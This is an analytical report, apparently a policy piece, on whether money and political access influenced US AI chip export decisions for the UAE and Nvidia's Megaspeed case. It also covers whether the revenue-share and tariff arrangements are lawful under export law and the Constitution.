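Trump has denied knowing about the sale. On February 2, 2026, he told reporters, "I don't know about it," and said that his sons were handling the business and "I guess they get investments from different people" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake*, 2026). That November, Ross Douthat of CBS pressed him on the family's businesses in an interview for *60 Minutes* (Raw Story, *Trump cornered on '60 Minutes' over family business interests*, 2026). Trump confirmed that he co-owns World Liberty but said he knew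 nothing about its UAE-linked investors (IBTimes UK, *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'*, 2026).

The Emirati side has said less. G42 did not immediately respond to Fortune, and the February reports by Fortune, ABC News and the Inquirer included no statement from the UAE government. Two earlier statements by the UAE's ambassador described only a public bargain. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) presented the chip partnership as an industry collaboration with investments in both countries. Two months later, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan* (Al Otaiba, 2025) stressed the security of the chips and the $1.4 trillion pledge. Both came out before the World Liberty stake became public, so neither is a response to the allegation.

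The American denials are firm, but each covers only part of the question. Wachsman can say what World Liberty intended, but he can't know why officials approved the chips. A trust run by Trump's children keeps him from managing the company day to day, but he still profits when it does well. Kelly described the trust to ABC News as blind, though blind trusts normally have an independent trustee.

Trump's denial that he knew about the stake matters more, because money can influence an official who doesn't know about it only through someone who does. If the denial is true, it is a good defense for the 2025 decisions, but it is weak for the July 2026 rule because reporters had asked him about the stake five months earlier.

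### What the timing can show

The sale came before every chip decision the Trump administration made for the UAE, which is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. The UAE already wanted the chips when Biden was president, and his administration refused for fear that they would reach China. Then, within a few days, the UAE's most powerful technology investor bought into Trump's family business and a new administration with a different view of exports took office. Either change could have led to the approvals.

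Tahnoon's involvement in both the World Liberty investment and the chip deal is also weak evidence that one influenced the other. He chairs G42, MGX and a sovereign wealth fund, and he brought the $1.4 trillion pledge to the White House. Any large technology deal with the UAE would probably have involved him even if he had not bought part of World Liberty.

The pace of the approvals is some evidence against a direct exchange of money for chips. G42 received nothing in the first licenses in October 2025 and was approved only in November, ten months after the sale. A bought decision might have come sooner, but resistance inside the government could have slowed a request that the president favored.

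Warren's August letter cites a Politico report that career staff warned of major security risks before the July 2026 rule and that the White House went ahead anyway. This shows that the decision was contested and the push came from the top, but presidents often overrule their staff for policy reasons. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the deal, told ABC News that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, "but we've got no way to know that".

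### The comparison with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia offers a partial test because it also wanted chips and dealt with the same administration, but no comparable Saudi stake in World Liberty is publicly known. If the stake had been decisive, the UAE should have gotten noticeably better access to chips than Saudi Arabia did.

Private money did not influence the UAE's access to chips in November 2025. The Commerce Department authorized the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for the UAE's G42, on the same day and with similar security conditions. The change of administration and both countries' investment pledges are enough to explain that decision. Qatar's deal a year later supports the same conclusion.

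By July 2026 the UAE had moved into the group of close partners and G42 no longer needed licenses, while Saudi Arabia remained in group D. The stake could explain the difference, but so could the reasons BIS cited: the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its export controls, and its status as a Major Defense Partner, which the Biden administration granted in September 2024, before the stake was sold. The Journal, in an article that Warren's letter also cites, reported that the chips were a reward for supporting the war, which would still be an exchange, but between governments.

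Warren and others dispute the security case. She calls the UAE a leading hub for diverting controlled goods to China and the Middle East, and the letter quotes experts who thought the relaxation "impossible to justify on national security or economic grounds". Even if the policy was bad, the administration could have had an honest motive for it, and the war provided an obvious one.

Saudi Arabia is also an imperfect comparison because Trump's family may have other financial ties there. Democrats have accused his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, of taking billions of dollars in fees and investments tied to Middle Eastern states where he also has a government role. If private money helped several Gulf states get chips, comparing them would hide its effect.

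The comparison therefore weakens the claim that the UAE got its first chips because of World Liberty, but it has much less bearing on the July 2026 rule. The war could explain why the UAE as a country got better terms, but not why BIS singled out MGX. The sentence about MGX is the official act that most needs an explanation, though it is far from proof of corruption.

### What Congress has asked for

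Democrats began raising questions before they knew about the stake. In 2025, after the Binance transaction, Senators Warren and Jack Reed called for an investigation of Witkoff. Eleven days before the Journal's article appeared, the House Oversight Democrats' staff report *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) accused the Trump family of running "digital pay-to-play schemes."

The article led to more specific requests:

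- On February 11, 2026, fifteen House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to examine whether the stake had influenced the licenses.
- Two days later, according to Catenaa's *Warren, Kim demand CFIUS probe of UAE crypto deal* (2026), Warren and Senator Andy Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks, had reviewed the purchase. They wanted an answer by March 5.
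- On June 23, the senior Democrats on five Senate bodies urged the Republican chairmen to hold hearings. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), said officials should explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when.
- On August 19, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked Lutnick whether he had ever discussed export controls on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. They also asked whether Trump or his staff had told BIS to change the UAE's status, and set a deadline of September 2.

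The most useful testimony so far came in July, before the August letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he had taken part in no such conversations, according to the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). He did not say whether Lutnick had. Kessler's answer makes it less likely that anyone approached him directly. His answer does not cover the White House, whose officials, Politico reported, had overruled the staff.

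Democrats made all these requests as the minority party, so they could ask for records but not subpoena them. They will gain subpoena power in January 2027, when they take control of the House. On November 18, Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, told about a dozen of Trump's relatives, officials and associates to preserve their records. According to House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026), the letters to Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump concern alleged conflicts of interest and their stakes in World Liberty, and the letter to Kushner concerns his investment firm.

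Garcia has not yet said in detail what he will seek on chips. His letter to Eric Trump, published by House Oversight Democrats (2026), covers World Liberty and the possibility that businesses paid for preferential treatment, but it doesn't mention the UAE or export licenses. An investigation limited to those topics could establish how much the family earned without establishing why BIS approved any export licenses.

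The White House is likely to resist the planned inquiries. NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) reported that White House counsel Will Scharf warned Garcia on November 9 that Democratic investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Legal experts broadly rejected this, citing Congress's oversight powers. A White House spokeswoman called the inquiries a "sham".

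World Liberty also faces questions about its own financial troubles. Its cryptocurrency lost more than 60 percent of its value within 24 hours in late November, according to Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble* (2026), and USD1 briefly fell below a dollar. On December 4, four Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked regulators to investigate. *Democrats Call for World Liberty Probe, Seek Delay in Bank Charter Approval* (Terrett, 2026) reports that they also want the government to share its findings with Congress before giving final approval to the company's planned trust bank.

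Tahnoon also has an interest in that decision, because he and his co-investors own 49 percent of the company that would hold the bank, according to a Journal report summarized in The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). So he and the president's family were still in business together a month after the July rule.

### Records that would settle it

The most useful government records are the license files and the drafts of the July rule. They should show who first proposed each decision, who objected, and whether the White House had already decided. The House Democrats asked the inspector general for nearly all of this about the 2025 licenses. The drafts of the July rule should also show who added the sentence about MGX. If career staff proposed it and explained why, the suspicion would be much weaker. If the White House sent it without giving a reason,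 investigators would want to know who had asked for it.

Among private records, the sale contract and any side agreements would show what the buyer expected to receive. Early drafts could show whether the parties had agreed on the price before the November 2024 election, when Trump might still have lost. If they had, the sale would look more like an ordinary investment. Bank records would show who received the money and when the second half of the payment arrived. Messages between World Liberty, Tahnoon's staff and US officials would show whether anyone discussed the company and the chips together.

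If CFIUS reviewed the purchase, it may have a file on it. In the letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren and Kim wanted assurance that any review would be free of political favoritism. A file from 2025 would show which officials knew about the stake while the government was still deciding on the UAE's access to chips.

Congress may be able to get some of the BIS records without a subpoena. In July 2026 Warren invoked ECRA to demand documents from Kessler about gaps in the controls on China, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Her August letter about the UAE only requested information, although she could presumably have invoked ECRA there too.

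These records could prove an explicit trade but could not fully rule out an unspoken one, because officials may favor a family's business partner without being asked and would leave little trace of it. The best evidence against influence would be that officials who did not know about the stake recommended the same approvals and gave their reasons.

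## Whether chip makers' political access has affected enforcement

Chip makers want export approvals as much as their customers do, and they can more easily reach the officials who decide. Nvidia is the main case because it sells most of these chips and because Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, dealt with the president in person. Using such connections to affect a criminal or regulatory investigation would be more serious than persuading a president to loosen a rule, which is ordinary politics. In November 2026 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that investigators suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agents.

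### Arguing about a rule and asking about a case

When a chief executive argues against a chip rule, the president can ask other people whether the argument is right. The resulting rule is public and applies to every exporter, so opponents can challenge it. An investigation lacks both protections because agents investigate particular companies in secret, since anyone who learns what they know can prepare a cover story, warn others or destroy evidence. If a superior slows the agents down, outsiders may never hear about it.

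But investigators have to talk to chip makers, because they need the seller's records to find out where chips went. They usually get those records through the seller's lawyers. Commerce agents sometimes discuss a case with a company involved in it, according to the Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

Asking agents which records they want is routine cooperation, but a company lawyer who asks what they have found is seeking information the company should not normally get. An official who orders the agents to share their findings, or to be lenient, is interfering. The reported contact in the Megaspeed case went beyond routine cooperation, though nobody has publicly shown that any official gave such an order.

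### The inquiry into Megaspeed

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), published in mid-November, gives the official chronology. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.

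Nvidia may have known of the government's interest for longer. Tim Teter, its general counsel, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If that request went to Nvidia, the company took about half a year to cut Megaspeed off. How bad that looks depends on how many chips Nvidia sold in those months and what the authorities had told it, since a records request might not explain what a customer may have done.

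On December 8, 2026, prosecutors accused Shuwei Shao of conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, whom they had first charged in March (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The three allegedly sent servers containing Nvidia chips to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors say that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed, helped arrange their shipment, and ordered them through companies he controlled to hide who they were for (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). One alleged recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

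If prosecutors are right, a "no sell" list would have been a weak safeguard, because a supplier checking the buyer's name would have found one of Shao's companies. Their account would also explain why Commerce had asked about indirect sales.

These are allegations. Liaw is awaiting trial, Chang and Shao are fugitives, and Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. Before the new charges, Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and told the Associated Press that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal review. It also said that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025, according to a report from Taiwan by 黃 (2026), *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*.

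### The email from Nvidia's lawyer

In August 2025, two months after the inspection, Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes the Times report. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly in handling the case. A Commerce official gave Reuters a similar account, which appears in AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

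The agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked their boss, Kessler, who had power over their bureau. They couldn't know what Kessler had said to Nvidia. Some thought he had violated government procedure, according to the extract on Slashdot.

An innocent explanation is that a company facing a demand for its sales records might ask the head of the agency whom to talk to, and he might send it to the agents to avoid discussing the case himself. 黃 reported that Commerce officials say the senior official concerned did not tell investigators to share information with Nvidia and did not interfere. Kessler's reply to the agents supports this only a little, because he wrote it after they had told him about the emails, when almost any careful official would have given the same answer. A record of what he told Nvidia beforehand would be much better evidence.

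In November 2026 a BIS spokesperson said that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and enforces the rules aggressively, including against chip smuggling. Nvidia's spokesperson said that, as an American company, it talks to the department to supply information, answer questions and ask for guidance. AsiaOne carried both statements. Much of Nvidia's contact with BIS is surely ordinary cooperation of this kind, but the Times reported that Teter was seeking information about the inquiry, which is harder to describe that way.

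### Why the case moved to the Justice Department

The Commerce agents' work stopped suddenly in late 2025. The Times' sources said some officials feared the contact between Kessler and Nvidia could taint the case. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause, and the case moved to Justice to avoid any appearance that it had been compromised.

If this account is right, Nvidia's access did affect enforcement, though it persuaded no one. The agents refused the meeting, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. The investigation stopped anyway, because the contact had made it vulnerable. A company with political connections can disrupt a case this way without meaning to, so its lawyers have good reason not to mention those connections.

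The two departments gave a different impression in their joint statement, writing that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection. They gave no date or reason for the change and did not mention Teter's email, Kessler or a pause. In a second Taiwanese report, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, 吳 (2026) read the statement as denying that the inquiry had ever stalled and describing a normal handover. Handovers are normal, since only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. But agents and prosecutors often work on a case together, so a handover doesn't require the agents to stop.

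It is unclear how long the pause lasted or how strictly it limited the agents' work. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that his department had been investigating "for over a year" with Commerce and the FBI, so the agents may have resumed work fairly soon.

The December charges are evidence against the theory that officials moved the case to suppress it. Anyone who wanted to protect Megaspeed or Nvidia would have done better to leave the case in a bureau run by the president's appointee than to hand it to federal prosecutors. The pause may still have done harm. One of the men accused of working with Megaspeed is beyond prosecutors' reach, and outsiders can't tell whether a faster investigation would have caught him.

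Singapore's officers had joined the June inspection, and in September 2025 its government asked the United States for help with the case. It says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The request came within weeks of Teter's email, so the disruption in Washington could be the reason, but prosecutors also tend to hold evidence back when preparing a criminal case.

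The two departments defended their record by noting that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that Commerce's penalties in export cases were 18 times higher than under Biden. These figures are good evidence that enforcement has not collapsed. They are weaker evidence about Megaspeed, because a government can pursue smugglers energetically and still be careful around a company like Nvidia. A few large settlements can also greatly increase the penalty total.

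### Why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people that exporters generally need a license to supply. Adding Megaspeed would have warned every American exporter, whereas Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia. BIS can add a company without a trial. Commerce had not listed Megaspeed as of November 17, 2026, more than two years into its investigation if that began in early 2024.

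The Financial Times reported that Commerce had delayed the listing, according to 吳. The Treasury had reportedly pushed to blacklist the company, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the decision was Commerce's: "Commerce has the pen." Three days later, while defending Lutnick, Trump said, "He might have delayed it." Both quotations are in Public Trust Tracker's timeline. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

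The delay in listing Megaspeed is a more promising line of inquiry than the email. Political leaders decide whether to list a company, whereas the email concerned agents who refused to meet Nvidia's lawyer and so hardly seem to have been acting on its behalf. Prosecutors often ask other agencies not to act publicly while they build a case, which could explain the delay. That explanation is weaker here because Megaspeed had known it was under suspicion since June 2025, when agents went to its offices.

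Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it isn't obvious what it would have gained from a delay. It may have wanted to avoid publicity, since a listing in the autumn of 2025 would have publicly identified a large Nvidia customer as a security risk just as the administration was deciding whether China could have the more powerful H200. No public evidence shows that Nvidia asked for a delay or that Lutnick considered the publicity.

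### Jensen Huang's resignation

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law, according to Scribner's report on the December charges.

For export enforcement, the main question is whether the relationship had anything to do with Teter's email. Agents interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025, Teter wrote to them in August, and she left Megaspeed at the end of that month. This sequence suggests a connection but does not establish one. Nvidia had a separate reason to contact the agents, who had asked for a broad set of its sales records, and it had cut Megaspeed off before Teter wrote. The Times could not establish what led to the email. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation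 of Huang on November 8, and the board is well placed to find out who asked Teter to write and what he knew when he wrote.

Unnamed sources told reporters that President Trump learned of the relationship in October 2025, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised it again in May 2026, when Huang was about to join a presidential trip to China. Trump has denied hearing about it at the time of the trip. If the sources are right, Huang kept his access to the president while prosecutors were investigating a former Nvidia customer and intelligence officials were worried about Huang.

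### What Nvidia's access has bought

Huang had unusually good access to senior officials. Besides the China trip, he was photographed beside Lutnick in the Oval Office on July 29, 2026 (published by AsiaOne), and with Trump at a technology summit in Washington on October 8 (White House photograph, reproduced by Stanciuc). The table lists these contacts alongside the next major decisions on chips.

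| Contact | Decision that followed | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: Trump bargains with Huang over H20 sales to China | August 2025: Nvidia may sell the chips but is to pay 15 percent of the revenue | Favorable, at a price |
| May 2026: Huang joins Trump's trip to China | July 2026: approved buyers in the UAE no longer need licenses | Favorable |
| July and October 2026: Huang appears with Lutnick and then with Trump | November 2026: BIS restricts chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies | Unfavorable |

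The first row is the only case with direct evidence that the contact shaped the decision, because Trump described the bargaining himself. The UAE rule had other likely causes, above all the war with Iran. Nvidia's access also did not prevent decisions that cost it money, including the H20 ban in 2025 and the security conditions that delayed its H200 shipments in early 2026.

The November rule is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. BIS released it about a week after the scandal broke, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. A rule that hurts Nvidia just as its chief executive is falling from favor doesn't prove that he lacked influence before. The Treasury helped write the rule and had also reportedly wanted Megaspeed blacklisted, so other parts of the government may have lost patience with Commerce.

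Nvidia's total spending on lobbying and donations would not show how much its access has mattered. Spending reflects how much a company wants officials to listen, and a company that is losing the argument may spend more than one that is winning. Teter's email cost Nvidia almost nothing and would probably not appear in a lobbying report. According to Public Trust Tracker, there is no record of any payment to an official in the Megaspeed case. So far, the case involves political access but not the private benefit that Democrats allege in the World Liberty case.

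### Lutnick and Cantor Fitzgerald

Private benefit comes into it through a different set of questions. Before joining the government, Lutnick ran Cantor Fitzgerald, a Wall Street firm that his family still controls. Outlook India (2026) reported in November that his family's finances were under separate scrutiny, and a headline listed with 黃's article attributes to The New York Times a report linking the family's brokerage to computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Any such business would matter, because Lutnick's department decides which data centers in that region can get American chips. It would not by itself show that he had favored anyone. (Whether he has divested fully enough is a question for the conflict-of-interest rules.)

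On December 2, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to look into this. Her questions are in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). She asked:

- whether Lutnick directed Kessler to intervene in the Megaspeed investigation on Nvidia's behalf;
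- whether Lutnick gave Cantor Fitzgerald any non-public information about Nvidia, Huang or export enforcement;
- whether Cantor's financial interests influenced the department's decisions on Nvidia;
- what trades in Nvidia stock Trump and his immediate family had made in the past two years, and whether their interests had any influence;
- whether the department tracks the investments of officials who decide on export controls.

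Lofgren published no evidence that the answer to any of her first three questions is yes. In the first, she also assumes that Kessler intervened, which Commerce denies.

The two questions about Cantor concern different kinds of misconduct. A trading firm that learned early of an investigation into one of Nvidia's customers could profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price even if the investigation was handled perfectly. Phone records and trading data could show whether this happened. It would be harder to find out whether Cantor's interests had influenced policy, because an official who knows what his family owns could be influenced by it without speaking to anyone.

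The last question is the easiest to answer and perhaps the most useful. If Commerce doesn't track these investments, it has no good way to know which officials should stay out of which cases.

### The inspector general and Congress

The inspector general's office had already announced an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced computing chips. Such evaluations normally examine whether a program works, so evaluators could conclude that BIS has too few inspectors without examining why Kessler spoke to Nvidia. Lofgren therefore wants the evaluation to also cover the conduct of Lutnick and his top officials. The office can read the department's internal messages without a subpoena, which Democrats in Congress can't do yet. But she wrote to Duane Townsend, a senior Commerce official who is performing the inspector general's duties without holding the post. He would need courage to investigate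 the secretary.

On November 4 the Republican chairmen of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Huang to attend a closed briefing so they could learn how far national security had been at risk. On November 19 two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the Commerce Department had let a company "financially and personally linked to the Trump administration" interfere with enforcement. They wanted answers and documents by December 1.

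Nvidia had said it looked forward to engaging with Congress, and one result is Teter's account of the 2024 records request, which fills in the early part of the chronology, before the change of administration. The more important part begins in August 2025. Teter can discuss that too, since he wrote the email and presumably knows what Kessler had told Nvidia by then.

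## Whether export law allows chips to be traded for money or investment

The public bargains over chips could be illegal even if every official behaved honestly. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) forbids fees for export licenses. No court appears to have decided whether the charges on chip sales to China break either ban, and the law on investment pledges is even less settled.

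### What BIS may consider

ECRA's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), gives BIS broad discretion. The bureau may restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security, or when restrictions are necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". The listed purposes include stopping terrorism, promoting democracy and strengthening the defense industrial base. The president must also maintain American leadership in technology and manufacturing, and the commerce secretary may attach conditions to licenses.

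A defender of linking chip access to investment can find support here, since more computing power in Ohio arguably strengthens the industrial base, and closer economic ties with the UAE are a normal aim of foreign policy.

But ECRA mostly treats the economy as a reason for restraint. Officials must consider the economic effects before they impose a control, and may use controls "only to the extent necessary" for the listed aims, which do not include attracting foreign capital. Congress also told BIS to consider the economic effects of individual licenses, out of concern about harm. The licensing section, in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, requires BIS to deny a license if the export would do significant damage to the defense industrial base. It does not instruct BIS to favor an export because the buyer is investing elsewhere.

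Suppose BIS considers an order from a friendly country safe but refuses it because that country has promised no investment. The refusal makes nobody safer, so BIS would have to justify it as foreign policy. If BIS instead approves a risky order because of the promised investment, it could argue that the gain to American industry outweighs the risk. That argument is easier to reconcile with the statute, provided that someone has compared the gain with the risk.

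Congress also wrote that BIS may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement of policy. No decision could advance every aim, as the literal wording requires, so a more sensible reading is that each decision must serve the listed aims and nothing else. Investment for its own sake would then be an improper reason, though "foreign policy" is broad enough that a president could probably use it to justify seeking investment.

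Critics would probably gain little by also citing a clause that requires controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". The clause's examples are joint ventures, purchase orders and similar arrangements, which suggests that Congress wanted to stop exporters from escaping controls through clever contracts.

Courts will rarely settle such questions, because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including the part that lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. A challenger therefore has a stronger case when citing a specific ban than when making a general argument about purposes, and the payments conflict with two such bans.

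### The 15 percent share

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, but the deal's legal form was uncertain from the start. Within days, the White House said its legality and mechanics were still "being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation "codifying such requirement", Fortune (2025) reported.

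The sums involved were small. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports about $60 million in revenue from H20 sales under the new licenses. Fifteen percent of that is $9 million. AMD reported about $390 million in sales of its MI308 chip to China in the last quarter of 2025, 15 percent of which would be about $58 million. These 15 percent amounts are calculated from sales figures, and neither the companies nor the Treasury seems to have announced a payment.

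### The tariff route, step by step

When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let the more powerful H200 go to China for a 25 percent share, the administration built a more formal mechanism. In January 2026 it combined the BIS rule on case-by-case review with a new import tariff. The president based the tariff on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The law firm Pillsbury explains how the two fit together:

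1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Nvidia can't realistically ship them straight to China, because BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. Shipments from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial.
2. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States and owes a tariff of 25 percent of their value. On 1,000 chips with a declared value of $30,000 each (an invented figure), that is $7.5 million.
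3. An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample to confirm that the chips are within the technical limits.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to the licensed buyer in China. Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, a refund called drawback, but the president's proclamation rules this out. The government keeps the $7.5 million.

The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry and public agencies. The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. The tariff would therefore apply to very few chips other than those passing through the United States on their way abroad. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the tariff as applying to chips for any customer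 outside the United States, not only in China. But a buyer in Abu Dhabi can receive its chips directly from Asia, so only sales to China have to pass through the United States.

The tariff also covers only two small ranges of processing power and memory speed. The White House named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within them. The BIS rule covers everything below a ceiling, so an exporter could send a chip too weak for the tariff's ranges to China by the same route and owe no tariff.

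Pillsbury suggests that importers might avoid the charge because customs law allows some goods to enter duty-free for testing if the importer posts a bond and re-exports them on time. Nvidia evidently didn't count on this, since it told investors in its annual report that any H200 shipped under the program would be subject to the 25 percent charge.

Nvidia received its first H200 license, for small amounts, in February 2026. The chips then needed China's approval to enter, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived only that August. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. It also reported that the shipments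 had stopped. Kress, by then interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt and said there were no current plans for more shipments.

If all those chips were H200s and customs valued them at the sale price, the tariff on that quarter's sales came to $600 million. The true amount may be lower, because the value at import can differ from what the Chinese customer pays and because the Hopper generation also includes the H20, which the tariff does not cover. Still, the tariff is probably the first part of the arrangement to have earned the government a substantial sum.

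### Whether the tariff is an import measure at all

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) is the best neutral account of the legal dispute. It starts with whether Section 232 allows the tariff. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Section 232 lets a president charge fees on imports. In February 2026 the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had based on a different statute, and contrasted that statute with Section 232, which does authorize duties.

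The tariff is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Section 232, which is to change what the country imports when imports threaten its security. The commerce secretary found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but a tariff that exempts nearly all chips for American use does little to reduce that dependence. The chips that are taxed would not enter the country at all if BIS did not require testing there. The Congressional Research Service suggests that critics could describe the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the statute authorizes.

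Defenders can argue that the tariff encourages domestic production, because a company could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. That is fair, but a narrow tariff on two models, both nearing the end of their commercial lives, gives companies little reason to build a factory. Defenders can also argue that some chips for domestic use might fall outside the exemptions. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have weakened that deference.

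The Tax Policy Center criticized the 15 percent deal, warning that if the government can choose which products and producers pay, a company may use political influence to get an exception that its competitors can't. The commerce secretary's power to exempt additional uses gives companies a similar opportunity, but a limited one, because the uses must benefit American industry.

### The ban on license fees

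Under section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code, no "fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a license or other authorization. The section makes no exception for large companies, applicants willing to pay, or good causes.

The 15 percent share looks like a plain violation of the fee ban. The government agreed to grant licenses, and the companies agreed to pay a percentage of the sales those licenses allowed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the ban applies regardless of where the chips are shipped from. The ban mentions the submission, processing and consideration of an application but not the sales that follow, so a defender could argue that it covers only charges for handling the application. That reading would make the ban nearly useless, because BIS could process every application for free and charge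 any amount for approving it.

The 25 percent tariff is less clear-cut. Customs collects it, under a different statute, from anyone who imports the listed chips without an exemption. It would not apply to a chip made in Arizona and sold to China under the same license. Vivian Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group that litigates over technology safety, argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the separation between the tariff and the license is purely formal. She says the government has moved collection from licensing to customs, but the duty is still the price of a license.

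The words "in connection with" support Dong's reading, because Congress could have written a narrower ban. But the Congressional Research Service found no court decision that interprets the ban. A judge who reads statutes literally could hold that the charge is an import duty, regardless of what the president said when he announced it.

### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied it strictly. The Court has struck down taxes on the shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened the act of exporting, but it has allowed general taxes, such as one on the whole income of a company that mostly exported.

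The government may also charge exporters for services, such as docking at a public port. But in 1998 the Supreme Court rejected a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on how much the exporter used the harbor. A charge based on a percentage of chip revenue has the same defect. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he couldn't see how anyone could call the 15 percent a user fee.

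A different defense of the 15 percent share is that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and can go to China without entering the United States. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* notes that such chips are subject to US export controls but are not exported "from the states". Dong concedes that some court decisions support this reading, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

The tariff gives up the defense that the chips are not American exports. Requiring them to pass through the United States let the administration charge for them under an existing statute, but it also made them American exports. The administration's remaining argument is that the duty applies on import, before any export takes place. A court that looks at the form of the charge might accept this, but one that looks at how the charge works would notice that the chips enter only to be re-exported, and that the government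 refuses the usual refund when they leave.

Clark Packard of the Cato Institute told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that defenders of the charge might also argue that the Export Clause limits Congress, not the president, who was imposing the charge. He added that this argument only raises a more basic problem, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

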